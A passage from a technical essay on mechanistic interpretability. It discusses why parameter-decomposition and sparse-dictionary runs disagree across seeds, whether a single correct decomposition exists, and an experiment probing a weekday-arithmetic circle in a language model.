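Training on predictions alone made runs agree less for both transcoders and end-to-end SAEs. A free choice of axes could explain part of the disagreement between VPD runs, but so could failed training or a choice between several ways of dividing up the network. Comparing groups of components should remove the effect of free axes within each group, yet the similarity between grouped components was only 0.32. Either the grouping was poor or much of the disagreement has another cause.

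Studying a case where researchers already know which plane matters would help. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) adapts parameter decomposition to recover only the mechanisms that a network uses on a chosen set of inputs, which greatly reduces the computation. A researcher could apply it to prompts about adding days and check whether runs with different seeds recover the same plane but different axes. Mistral 7B would still be much larger than the models used in existing demonstrations, which Shi and colleagues note reach only about 100 million parameters.

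### More than one functional explanation

One objection to all these methods is that several explanations may account for a network's behaviour equally well. Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example. For every input in the training data, one could invent a separate set of weights that produces the right output on that input, and mark only that set as important. The resulting lookup table would reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly on the training data but reveal nothing about how the network works.

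In reply, they require more than matching outputs. The lookup table fails if its other entries can be switched on at the same time, because they interfere with the correct one. Adding later activations to the end-to-end objective similarly excludes dictionaries that reach the right prediction through different computations.

It is unclear how strict these demands should be. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that requiring complete robustness could rule out explanations they consider valid, because small amounts of interference from many unused parts can add up. They suggest requiring only enough robustness for the interventions a researcher plans to make. This is sensible in practice, but whether an explanation is acceptable then depends on the researcher's purpose.

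Another reply is to prefer the shortest explanation, the principle behind Braun and colleagues' original method. This favours a rotation over a table of all 49 sums of a weekday and a number from zero to six. But it doesn't favour any particular pair of axes on an evenly filled circle, because every pair takes equally long to describe.

Bushnaq and colleagues also doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. Networks may be easy to train partly because many different settings of their weights work equally well, and many different decompositions could work equally well too. They therefore care less about agreement between seeds than about whether a decomposition accurately describes the network's mechanisms.

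This answer is good for the axes of the weekday plane. Two pairs of axes that give the same weights also predict the same effect for any intervention on the plane as a whole, so researchers can treat them as equivalent. The answer is weaker when two decompositions differ on which inputs depend on which part of the network, because they then predict different effects from removing that part, and at least one prediction must be wrong.

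A researcher could look for a preferred angle without choosing a decomposition by moving an activation around the weekday circle in small steps and recording how quickly the network's predictions change. If the readout treats all days alike, the same pattern would appear in each seventh of the circle. A sharp change at only one or two places, such as the boundaries of the weekend, would be evidence that the network singles out a direction. The result could depend on the prompt, since the network might use the weekend boundary to answer a question about opening hours but not one about adding days.
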